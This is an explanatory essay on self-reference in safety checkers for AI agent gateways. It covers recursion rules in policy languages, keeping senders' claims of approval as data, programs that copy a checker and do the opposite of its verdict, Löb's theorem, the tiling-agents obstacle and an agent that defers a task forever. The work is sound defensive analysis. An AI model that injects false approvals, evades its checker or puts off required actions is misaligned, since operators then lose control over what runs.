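Suppose an order is revoked when another order that is not itself revoked cancels it. If order 3 cancels order 2, and order 2 cancels order 1, then orders 3 and 1 stand and order 2 does not. This rule works as long as orders can cancel only earlier orders. But the test on predicates rejects the rule regardless of the orders' dates, because "revoked" is defined in terms of its own negation.

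The finer test also has drawbacks. Marple, Salazar and Gupta (2017) point out in *Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding* that the ground instances can be exponentially larger than the policy. The result also depends on the current facts, so a policy that passes in the morning can fail at noon, when someone submits an unaudited request. The gateway has to answer by then, and the policy's author may not be available. The test on predicates is better for deciding whether to load a policy, because a policy that passes it is safe with any facts. The finer test is more useful for finding which requests a faulty policy affects.

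### How three kinds of language treat recursion

Some policy languages forbid recursion altogether. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that Rego bans recursion so that every evaluation ends. The compiler rejects any rule that refers to itself, directly or through other rules, even if the recursion involves no "not". A policy writer therefore can't use FORGE's rule for "Tainted" unchanged in Rego, although a built-in function for searching graphs covers many such cases.

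The Rego compiler also rejects rules that might be recursive. If a rule in the package "policy" looks up `data[input.path]`, the sender of the request could set the path to "policy" and make the rule refer to itself. The compiler rejects the rule even if a later condition excludes that value, because it doesn't analyse the condition. Starting the path with a fixed key, as in `data.children[input.path]`, avoids the problem because the lookup can never reach the rule's own package.

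This ban rules out some policies that would have worked. In *define rego rule which can check authorization on another REST endpoint*, a question on OPA's forum, a user wanted to grant access to a folder if the same policy would grant access to a related project. The second request has a different address, so the folder rule wouldn't apply to it and the chain would end after one step. The compiler reported recursion because both requests go through the rule "grant". Styra's *circular-import*, a page about a style checker for Rego, explains that the language lets packages import each other if no rule is recursive, but advises reorganising the code.

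Cedar has no loops either. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that evaluation usually takes a number of steps proportional to n, and at worst to n². Policies also can't change the application's data, so the engine can evaluate them in any order and reach the same decision. Access control most often needs recursion for groups within groups, which Cedar handles with a built-in operator, `in`, that follows a hierarchy of users and resources.

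Many Datalog systems accept recursion but require stratification. The Datalog engine Soufflé, for example, forbids the even loop because it cannot compute either relation before the other. FORGE also accepts recursion but requires stratification.

The answer set systems s(ASP) and s(CASP) accept every kind of loop and detect odd ones, which pass through "not" an odd number of times. Marple and colleagues describe how s(ASP) builds a graph of calls and marks the rules on any odd cycle. Because programmers use odd loops to write constraints, s(ASP) keeps the marked rules, turns each into a consistency check, and adds all the checks to every query.

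The successor, s(CASP), also checks for odd loops at run time. *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2018) explains that a call fails if its negation is among the calls that led to it. The search for allow(r1) soon reaches "not allow(r1)" and fails, whereas Prolog would search forever.

Stopping the search still leaves other requests without verdicts under stable models. The check from Rule 1 requires every request to be either allowed or on hold, and r1 can be neither. This check runs with every query, so a gateway that treats failure as refusal would block every request until someone audits r1.

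| Rules | Rego | Soufflé | s(CASP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tainted" defined through "Tainted" | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Release and embargo (even loop) | Refused | Refused | Accepted, with two possible answers |
| Orders that revoke earlier orders | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Original two-rule policy | Refused | Refused | Accepted, but every query fails until r1 has an audit |

Soufflé's approach is usually the best of the three for a gateway because it permits the recursion needed to trace data and still guarantees a definite answer. A full ban on recursion is simpler to explain and is sufficient for policies that only compare attributes. Run-time detection is better suited to design tools, where an author can investigate a failed query.

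### Submitted text is data

The graph test examines rules, but an input can also refer to the system. For example, if a message to an agent read "the policy has approved this" and the system stored that sentence as the fact approved(r), the sender would decide the verdict instead of the policy.

Tarski's division of language into levels prevents self-reference. Logicians call the language under discussion the *object language* and the language used to discuss it the *metalanguage*. In a safety system, the sender's text belongs to the object language, and the rules about that text belong to the metalanguage. The program that reads the checker's verdicts and applies a default is one level higher.

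The system should record a message claiming that r is approved as asserts(sender, approved(r)). This record is true even if the sender is lying. The same method handles the message "the checker will refuse this message". The system records only that someone wrote those words, and no paradox arises because no rule depends on whether they are true.

Each predicate then needs a fixed owner, so that senders cannot assert predicates they don't own. For example, only the approval system may write "approved", and only the checker may derive "allow". Fitting and Ben-Jacob similarly *reserve* certain relations in their mathematics, which rules can use as conditions but not as conclusions.

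OPA provides part of this separation. According to Open Policy Agent, the request arrives in a document named `input`, and rules define other documents. If a sender adds a field named "approved", it becomes `input.approved` and doesn't change any rule named `approved`. But the policy author can undo the separation with one line, `allow if input.approved`, which the compiler accepts because it contains no circular reference.

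Sometimes the system should accept an assertion, as when a manager approves a payment by email. The operator can write "approved(r) if asserts(s, approved(r)) and manager(s)". This is safe if the gateway verifies who sent the email and the personnel department decides who is a manager. If someone adds "manager(s) if asserts(s, manager(s))", anyone can become a manager by claiming to be one. These rules are also stratified, so passing the graph test does not show that a policy keeps assertions and facts apart.

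The levels can also mix before the rules run. A language model that translates messages into facts may record "approved" when it should record "asserts". AWS's Automated Reasoning checks accept the user's statements as premises, so a VALID result does not confirm that those statements are true. Programs that build rules by pasting a sender's text into a template are riskier still, because the text can contain a rule. This is the same attack as SQL injection, and the defence is to pass the text as a value that the engine never parses.

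### Circles that the graph does not contain

The test covers only the rules it receives. If one department's file contains Rule 1 and another's contains Rule 2, each file passes alone, because "hold" has no rules in the first file and "allow" has none in the second. The circle appears when someone loads both files. In OPA, the modules of a single package can come from different directories, so the operator has to test the combined policy whenever any part changes. If the new combination fails, the gateway can keep running the last version that passed.

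Programs that assemble rules as they run make this harder. In *Breaking the Negative Cycle*, Starup, Madsen and Lhoták (2023) study Flix, a programming language in which functions can build and combine sets of rules. Testing each set at run time means repeating the work and stopping the program if a set fails, so they prefer to test in advance every combination that the program's types allow. This can reject harmless programs. One of their examples solves one set of rules completely before passing the results to another, so no cycle forms, but a graph of all the rules together contains a negative cycle. They avoid this false alarm by using type information to show that the rules never occur in the same set.

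Data can also make rules circular. RDF, a format for linked data, stores every fact as a triple of subject, property and object, and a standard RDF rule lets the data declare one property to be a special case of another. *Stratified Negation in RDF Rules* (Küchenmeister, Ivliev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university where every participant in a course is a student, and a teacher who is not a student is an examiner. If a single triple makes "examiner" a special case of "participant", then a teacher who becomes an examiner also becomes a participant, and so a student, which removes the reason for being an examiner.

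A graph with a separate node for each property would miss this circle, because the connection is in the data. A check using one node for all triples would catch it, but would also reject every rule that derives a triple from the absence of another. Küchenmeister and colleagues propose a test that follows possible chains of rule applications and discards those that violate a stated constraint. Whoever writes the rules can then keep them and add a constraint that forbids the dangerous triple. Their prototype handled sets of thousands of rules.

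Other circles run through software outside the checker. Suppose an application uses Cedar for Rule 1 and its own code for Rule 2, setting a "hold" attribute whenever Cedar allows an unaudited request and removing it whenever Cedar denies one. Each evaluation gives a definite verdict, but r1 alternates between allowed and denied. In OPA, a rule can call another service with `http.send`. If that service requests the same decision from OPA, the calls repeat until one times out. To find such circles, the operator has to add edges by hand for every program that reads a verdict and writes a fact.

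That method fails when the connection is inside the input. If a checker is deciding whether a submitted program is safe, the graph has a node for "safe" but none for the program's instructions. Those instructions may include a description of the checker, which the program may use to work out the verdict and do the opposite.

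## Judging programs that ask the checker about themselves

AI agents often write small programs and send them to a gateway to run. The checker then has to judge from the code whether the program is safe to run. The program can do arithmetic, loop without limit and contain a copy of the checker. It is a theorem that no checker can give a correct verdict on every such program. People often draw broader conclusions from this theorem than it supports, and a gateway can still offer firm guarantees.

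Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what a checker can establish about three rules:

- **Safety:** the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as deleting a database.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives.
- **Response:** the program eventually returns an answer on every input.

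### Certificates

Suppose the checker has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each verdict needs a *certificate*, which is a finite piece of evidence that a verifier can check in finite time. A rulebook R with verifier V covers these programs:

{p : V(R, p, c) = 1 for some certificate c}

A certificate that a program deletes the database can be the number of steps the program takes to do so. The verifier runs the program for that many steps and checks whether the database has been deleted. A certificate that a program is safe might be a proof in some logic.

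V always finishes, but the checker has to try the possible certificates in turn and, like any proof search, this may never end if none is valid. A rulebook can therefore *confirm* a group of programs, meaning that some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else.

If both rulebooks were sound and complete, the checker could search them in parallel, and one of the two searches would succeed for every program. The checker would then reach a correct verdict on every program in finitely many steps.

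### Why "never" has no certificate

Alan Turing's halting problem, deciding whether a given program halts on a given input, has no general solution. Suppose a procedure D could always decide this correctly. We could then write a program G that takes the code of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. G then loops forever if D answers yes and halts if D answers no. When G receives its own code, either answer from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

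Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. However, no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it runs forever. If one could, we could run it alongside the program and always learn whether the program halts. That would give us D, which cannot exist.

Let M be any program with a fixed input. The table shows five programs that contain M and run it without any visible effect. Whether each one follows its rule depends on whether M halts.

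| Rule | What the program does | If M halts | If M never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Runs M, then deletes the database | Violates | Complies |
| Confidentiality | Runs M, then publishes the secret | Violates | Complies |
| Confidentiality | If the secret is 0, publishes 0; if it is 1, runs M and then publishes 0 | Complies | Violates |
| Response | On input n, runs M for n steps; loops forever if M has halted by then, otherwise answers | Violates | Complies |
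| Response | Runs M, then answers | Complies | Violates |

If a verdict appears in the last column, no rulebook can confirm every case of it, because that would mean confirming every case in which M never halts. For safety, only "complies" appears there, so a checker can confirm every violation by running the program until it deletes the database, but it cannot certify every safe program. For confidentiality and response, both verdicts appear in the last column, so neither rulebook can be complete.

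The two runs prove a leak if they publish different values in the same position. If one run has published a value and the other has published nothing there yet, they don't prove a leak, because the missing value may still come. Pérez-Acle assumes an observer who can't see the clock or tell whether a silent program has stopped, and the analysis would have to change for a different observer.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published the construction in the first row in a 2021 paper arguing that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Pérez-Acle credits them and adds the other two rules.

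Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends undecidability to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains a delete instruction, which a checker can always determine.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a certificate can establish only those rules about visible behaviour that a finite record of events can permanently confirm. "Calls the audit service on input 0" qualifies because nothing the program does later can undo the call, whereas "Never deletes the database" does not, because the next step may delete it. The advice to policy writers is to require something that a program visibly does. However, a rule that a checker can confirm may no longer be the rule the operator wanted, since a program that calls the audit service may still delete the database afterwards.

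### A safe program that its checker never certifies

The halting argument shows that a sound rulebook must miss some safe programs. A self-referential program provides an example for any given rulebook. Call it q. It contains a copy of the permission rulebook R and its verifier V, and it works as follows:

1. Construct a copy of its own code. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can do this in any general programming language.
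2. Try each possible certificate c in turn and compute V(R, q, c).
3. If the verifier accepts one, perform the forbidden operation.

If R had a certificate for q, the search would find it and q would perform the forbidden operation. R would then have certified an unsafe program, so it would not be sound. A sound R therefore has no certificate for q. The search never ends, so q never reaches step 3 and is safe.

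Unlike request r1 in the two-rule policy, q doesn't create a paradox. It reacts only to a certificate, so the checker can leave it undetermined without contradiction. Like Gödel's sentence, the claim "q is safe" is true but has no proof in the system it refers to.

R cannot use our proof that q is safe as the certificate, because the proof assumes that R is sound, and R cannot prove its own soundness. An operator who trusts R can put q on the permitted list by hand. This is safe because q searches only its own copy of the old rulebook. The same construction then produces another safe program that the enlarged rulebook does not certify.

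It matters whether a program consults a copy of the checker or the live one. Suppose a program calls the live checker over the network and misbehaves if the checker approves it. The program is safe only while it is unapproved, so an operator who notices that it is harmless and adds it to the approved list makes it dangerous.

These programs don't have to be large, since q is longer than the checker only by a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers, one of which approves any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the rest of q added 938 to 949 characters. None of them certified its own q, and no q performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. The checker that reads the text doesn't certify its q because q has to contain the forbidden operation in order to perform it if certified.

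### What a time limit changes

Gateways usually limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, the checker only has to decide whether the program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. It can always do this by running the program in isolation for T steps. A designer may hope for a checker that reads the code and answers faster.

No checker can correctly decide for every program, in far fewer than T steps, whether it performs a forbidden operation within T steps. Given a checker D, we can write a program d that runs D on d's own code with the limit T. If D returns "permitted", d performs the forbidden operation, and if D returns "forbidden", d stops. D is therefore wrong about d if it returns either result early enough for d to act within the limit. A checker that is always correct must run until d has no time left to act, which takes about T steps, apart from the overhead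 of running one program inside another.

Checking the full T steps gives the correct verdict, "permitted", because d is still waiting for that verdict at step T and has done nothing forbidden. But d would do something forbidden soon afterwards if it kept running, so the verdict is useful only if the gateway stops d at T.

The code of d barely grows with T, because it only has to store T, and doubling T adds one binary digit. A short program can therefore require a very long check. The same argument applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A program with m bits of state has at most 2ᵐ different states, so a checker can in principle decide whether it is safe, but for some programs of this size, an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. For 64 bits, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or nearly 600 years at a billion steps per second.

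Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against the version of d written for it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full limit was ever right, and it was right every time. Of the other seven, one ran the program for half the limit, one ran it for √T steps, and one searched its text for the forbidden operation. Of the remaining four, one always permitted, one always forbade, one judged by length, and one flipped a coin. The coin-flipping checker was always wrong because the experiments used fixed random seeds, so d could reproduce the flips. d could not predict a truly random coin, but a checker that is right half the time is no use for deciding which programs to permit.

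To use this trick, d must be able to run or call the checker. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges, because otherwise one of them could hold a copy of it. A gateway can therefore block d by giving submitted programs too little memory to run the checker and no access to its interface, but this doesn't help with programs that are hard to judge for other reasons.

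### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

A theorem about all programs doesn't show how common the hard ones are. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested whether a short trial run would catch the unsafe ones. About 35,000 programs (1.6%) were unsafe. An 8-step trial missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but the share it missed rose with length, reaching 30.2% at length 24. At that length, a 16-step trial missed 2.9% and a 32-step trial missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step trial missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step trial missed none.

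For confidentiality, trials of 64 steps or more wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on length, and the share did not fall as the trials got longer. At 1,024 and 4,096 steps, every wrongly forbidden program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other wherever the trial stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The sample supports this for random programs of this kind, but people and language models don't write random instructions. The programs used three registers and had at most 24 instructions. The error counts also left out programs whose status the analysis could not settle, and late violations may be most likely in those programs. Pérez-Acle states that the paper does not estimate how deployed agents behave.

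It also takes little skill to write a program whose violation a 128-step trial would miss. One of the paper's templates counts down from a number k and then performs the forbidden operation at step 2k + 3, so starting from 63 puts the violation at step 129. A program written in good faith can also act late, for example by deleting old records after thirty days. The 128-step trial missed nothing in this sample, but an operator should not treat 128 steps as a safe setting for other programs.

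### A program as hard as Goldbach's conjecture

Some programs are hard to judge even though they contain no copy of the checker. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproven, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

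Goldbach's conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, according to an updated post by Explaining Science (2019), but that could change quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. A proof of the conjecture would serve as a certificate for the program, while a counterexample would show that the program is unsafe.

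The halting argument shows that no single procedure can judge all programs correctly. For any one program, a correct checker trivially exists, since either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it, though we may not know which. "Nobody can certify this program today" is therefore a statement about current mathematics and doesn't follow from the halting argument.

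With a time limit of a million steps, the Goldbach program is harmless whether or not the conjecture is true. In a test of that length it got only as far as 2,000,004, and mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A control program based on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, violated the rule at step 1,001.

### A list between "must admit" and "may admit"

A gateway doesn't need a verdict on every program. It needs to admit the programs that its users depend on and keep out the forbidden ones. Let O be the programs it must admit, P all the permitted programs, and A the programs it actually admits. The requirement is

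O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle calls such a set A a *separator*. If the gateway must always answer, it needs an A whose membership is decidable. If it may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, it only needs to be able to confirm that members of A belong to it. Excluding q does no harm because nobody depends on it.

If O contains every safe program, no separator exists, because A would have to equal P. If O is limited, a separator can be very simple. For example, the gateway could admit only programs that load a number and return it. The list of programs with no forbidden operation anywhere in their code is larger and just as easy to check, but it can exclude many safe programs. In an exhaustive test of tiny machines, it admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state machines.

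The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier works this way on a larger scale, and it too rejects some safe programs. Zheng and colleagues describe one that read a field in a provably safe way. The verifier rejected it because the compiler, with optimisation turned off, had translated the read into a form the verifier did not recognise.

Developers often respond by rewriting a program until it is on the list. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that worked around rejections of safe programs in projects including Cilium, Aya and Katran. In 27 of them, the developers split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of another program, BMC, had to divide it into seven parts. The rewriting takes work, and the need for it shows that O included programs that A did not.

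Verifier designers can also enlarge A. The eBPF verifier tracks the range of each value and any of its binary digits that are known. If the known digits mean that a value must be even but the range allows only 7, no such value exists, so the program can never reach that point. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) adds a quick test for such contradictions. The standard verifier rejected five safe test programs because it found unsafe operations on impossible branches, while the modified verifier accepted all five. Both gave the same verdicts on 5,563 existing test cases, including 1,514 programs that a verifier must reject. These results are good evidence that the change does not make the verifier accept unsafe programs, although only a proof could establish this for all programs.

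*Proof-carrying code* requires the sender to attach a proof of safety to the program. The checker only has to verify the proof, so it always finishes, and it rejects any program without a valid one. It also rejects safe programs whose senders cannot find a proof, or whose proofs are too long for it to accept.

Language models make this approach more practical because they can now write many proofs along with the code, as the AxDafny results showed. Checking a proof can also be far easier than finding it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof language, and Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups confirmed it a day after it appeared.

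A gateway can also watch a program as it runs and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This enforces "never delete the database" without predicting what the program will do. It cannot enforce "always answer eventually" unless a deadline is added, because a program that is still running might answer later.

### Does Gödel's theorem defeat every set of guardrails?

Several recent papers use similar mathematics to make larger claims about AI safety. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that Apostol Vassilev, who works there, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish this conclusion, though it may well be true of current chatbots.

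*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. The argument concerns the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that a policy blocks. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. A program can search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it ever output an x, its own length would make the proven statement false. A sound checker therefore never accepts a proof of such a statement for large n, even when the statement is true.

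This unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail will catch it. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, and a one-line filter catches them all. Chaitin's theorem applies to this policy as much as to any other, yet no prompt containing the word gets past the filter. An attacker can still ask about bombs without using the word, but that exploits the difference between the policy and what its author wanted, which the theorem doesn't cover.

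The proof's search also goes through the blocked prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that a program can list them. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that no checker can recognise them all.

Vassilev offers a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the correct verdict for each one exists, although it would be far too large to build. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about programs is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as confirming the theorem.

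The paper's practical argument is better. Attackers disguise requests as fiction, build up to them over a conversation, or use sentences that have both an innocent and a harmful reading. NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating frequently, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but its support comes from the record of successful attacks, not from Gödel's theorem.

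Some guardrails meet the conditions of an impossibility theorem. Suppose a policy is to refuse any prompt whose attached program would ever delete a file. If the program can be written in a general-purpose language and run with no time limit, the halting argument applies in full.

### Is it too hard for a system to verify its own reading of the rules?

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether an AI system can verify that it has interpreted its rules consistently. In Young's model, a statement contains n ambiguous terms with two meanings each, and constraints exclude some combinations of meanings. The statement asserts that at least one combination satisfies all the constraints. Young proves that deciding whether the statement is true is NP-complete by translating the standard problem 3-SAT into this form, with each variable becoming a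 term and each clause becoming a constraint.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the self-reference. None of the constraints depends on whether the statement is true, so the task is an ordinary search for a consistent combination. It has nothing like the circle in r1 or the copied checker in q, and the answer is always computable.

The paper's example is easy to solve. "Helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or also correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Under one constraint, doing what users ask rules out not recording conversations. Under the other, correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Each constraint links only two terms, and problems made up entirely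 of such constraints can be solved quickly at any size.

Young infers that a system that answers quickly cannot have carried out a complete check, reasoning that NP-hard problems typically take exponential time in the worst case. For 3-SAT, this assumption is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers refuted in October 2026. The proof of NP-completeness still holds because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but the refutation removes the basis for the inference about response times. That inference was already weak for small rule sets, since twenty terms give about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check in moments.

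Young replies to the point about easy cases by arguing that attackers look for the hardest ones. That is a good reply when the attacker chooses the problem, as with program d. Here the operator writes the rules and their meanings, which make up the problem, so an attacker who can only submit prompts has much less influence over it.

For a designer, the more useful question in the paper is whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example, the five readings disagree about every term. Finding one consistent reading doesn't establish which one the operator meant, so Young suggests that the system should stop and ask.

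### Can anyone verify a general AI?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe, either now or after it modifies itself. The claim about certifying it now relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide a safety property for all programs. The theorem does not prevent a developer from verifying one system, which is usually all they need to do, and they can design that system so that a proof is possible.

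According to the paper, restricting the question to finite computers does not help because of Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. No procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure, so none can certify safety across every finite hardware configuration. But an operator has particular hardware, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single fixed finite system. The remaining objection is that deciding it can take a prohibitive amount of computation in the worst case.

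In the argument about self-modification, an update rule turns one program into the next. If the rule makes some safe programs unsafe, then under a few technical conditions no procedure can tell, for every starting program, whether an update will preserve its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

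The theorem excludes only a method that works for every starting program, so a particular system may still be verifiable by a method that works for it. For example, a program could print 1 on every input and, at each update, rewrite itself to print the next number. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but a short proof shows that no version would ever print 0. The update rule may ruin other programs, so the theorem's conditions can all hold while this proof remains valid.

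Gumbau Mezquita also rejects having one AI supervise another, arguing that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must also modify itself, so it needs a supervisor of its own. Proof-carrying code avoids the first step of this regress because the program that checks a proof can be far less capable than the system that writes it, and can stay fixed while that system changes. A gateway can then refuse every update without a valid proof, though this also blocks some harmless ones. The operator still has to trust the checker, and the updates may include changes to the checker itself.

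## Handling claims about the checker's own reliability

An update to a checker may come with the claim "if you accept me, I am safe", and a program that submits a theorem for verification may add "if you prove this, it is true". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for a checker that can reason about arithmetic, adopting the second claim amounts to adopting the theorem itself. Both claims look harmless because they are conditional, rather than outright assertions that the update is safe or that the theorem holds.

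The first claim can also be true simply because its condition fails, like the parental-leave rule for an employee with 6 months' service. It is therefore true of every update the checker rejects, however dangerous.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let T be the theory that the checker uses, and write □P for "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is short:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

A machine must be able to list T's axioms, and T must contain enough arithmetic to construct self-referential sentences and to meet three conditions on □:

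- **Condition 1:** If T proves P, then T proves □P. Given a proof, T can verify it by calculation.
- **Condition 2:** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). T can show that joining two proofs gives a third.
- **Condition 3:** T proves □P → □□P. T can show that it meets the first condition.

Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, meets all these requirements, and so does the logic of a proof language such as Lean. A small policy like the two-rule example does not, so the theorem does not apply to it.

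The proof starts from the supposition that T proves □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P). S is true exactly when a proof of S would guarantee P. Gödel's numbering makes this possible, as it did for the sentence G.
2. T proves S → (□S → P). This is one half of step 1.
3. T proves □S → □(□S → P). If S has a proof, T can join it to the proof from step 2 and get a proof of "□S → P".
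4. T proves □S → (□□S → □P). If "S is provable" has a proof as well, T can join that too and get a proof of P.
5. T proves □S → □P. Condition 3 supplies the □□S that step 4 needed.
6. T proves □S → P. The supposition allows T to go from □P to P.
7. T proves S. By step 1, S is equivalent to the statement that T proved in step 6.
8. T proves □S. T now has a proof of S and can verify it.
9. T proves P. This follows from steps 6 and 8.

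The converse is easy to prove, because a theory that proves P also proves that every statement implies P. T therefore proves "if T proves P, then P is true" for exactly the claims it already proves.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words, that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it explains why the rulebook R could not certify the program q by proving its own soundness.

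### "I am provable"

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "G is not provable", and a consistent theory T does not prove it. T does prove a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable". The equivalence includes □H → H, where □H means "H is provable", so H follows by Löb's theorem. In a logic program, the truth-teller is the rule "p if p". A rule engine does not derive p from this rule, because it cannot reason about its own proofs.

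A sender can't use this to get other, unprovable claims accepted. Suppose someone submits a sentence K, equivalent to "K is provable, and this program is safe". If T proves K, it also proves that the program is safe. Conversely, if T proves that the program is safe, then K is equivalent in T to "K is provable", and T proves K the same way it proved H. So T proves K exactly when it proves that the program is safe.

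### A checker that vouches for itself

Suppose an operator wants to record that the checker is sound, and adds the rule "whatever this checker proves is true" for all claims, where "this checker" includes the new rule. The enlarged theory contains □P → P for every P, so by Löb's theorem it proves every P. The checker is now unsound, because it proves that each program is both safe and unsafe.

If the checker accepts the premise "if you can prove this claim, the claim is true", and "you" means the checker with that premise included, then the checker can prove the claim. It should therefore treat the premise as an assertion of the claim, and ask the sender for the same evidence it would require for the claim itself.

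The effect of a rule that says a checker's proofs are reliable depends greatly on which checker it refers to. Version 2 of a checker can contain the rule "whatever version 1 proves is true". If version 1 is sound, the rule is true and version 2 is sound as well. A checker's theory may also be able to prove that the checker's code accepts only derivations that follow its rules. This is a statement about strings of symbols, so it doesn't establish that the rules lead only to truths. A checker that already has a proof of P can accept P without any general principle about its own reliability.

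### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper on AI systems that rewrite themselves. The paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, models *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, in a repeating pattern.

Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. Building a successor, B, is also an action, so A needs a proof that B is safe. B will use the same theory and the same criterion. A cannot go through B's actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A has not foreseen. B may also be far more capable than A. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents reliable reasoning about such future versions as one part of making self-improving AI safe. A therefore needs a general argument:

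1. B performs an action only if B has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that B performs is safe.

A can establish the first step from B's code. The second step needs □P → P for every claim P that B might prove, but T proves this implication only for claims it already proves. So A cannot approve B, even if B is an exact copy of A.

A can approve a successor B that reasons only in a weaker theory T, if A's own theory includes the assumption that everything provable in T is true. But B then cannot approve a successor that reasons in T, so each generation has to be weaker than the one before.

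An agent that trusts its successors completely can put off a task forever. Suppose it must eventually press a button, but may wait if it can prove that somebody will press the button later. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that somebody will press it later, and it trusts whatever that version proves. It concludes that the button will be pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox, and shows that naive designs suffer either from it or from the Löbian obstacle. A fixed deadline prevents the endless delay, because the version running on the last day can't rely on a later one.

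### A car that proves its way onto the slow road

Self-reference can also lead a system astray when all its proofs are correct. Suppose an autonomous car can take a fast road, which would get it to its destination at 1pm, or a slow road, which would get it there at 2pm. The car has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program, which works as follows:

1. List every sentence of the form "if I take FAST, I arrive at x, and if I take SLOW, I arrive at y", where x and y are 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. There are nine.
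2. Shuffle the list.
3. For each sentence in turn, search for a proof of up to a million characters.
4. As soon as a proof turns up, take the road with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

By chance, the first sentence after the shuffle is "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take SLOW, I arrive at 2pm". Call it C. The car can reason about C like this:

1. Suppose C has a proof.
2. Then the program will find it and take SLOW, because 2pm is earlier than 3pm.
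3. According to the map, SLOW leads to arrival at 2pm, so the second half of C is true.
4. The car will not take FAST, so "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm" is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. So if C has a proof, C is true.

By Löb's theorem, the car can now prove C without the supposition. It finds the proof, takes the slow road and arrives at 2pm. C is true only because the car didn't take the fast road, which also makes "If I take FAST, I arrive at 1pm" true.

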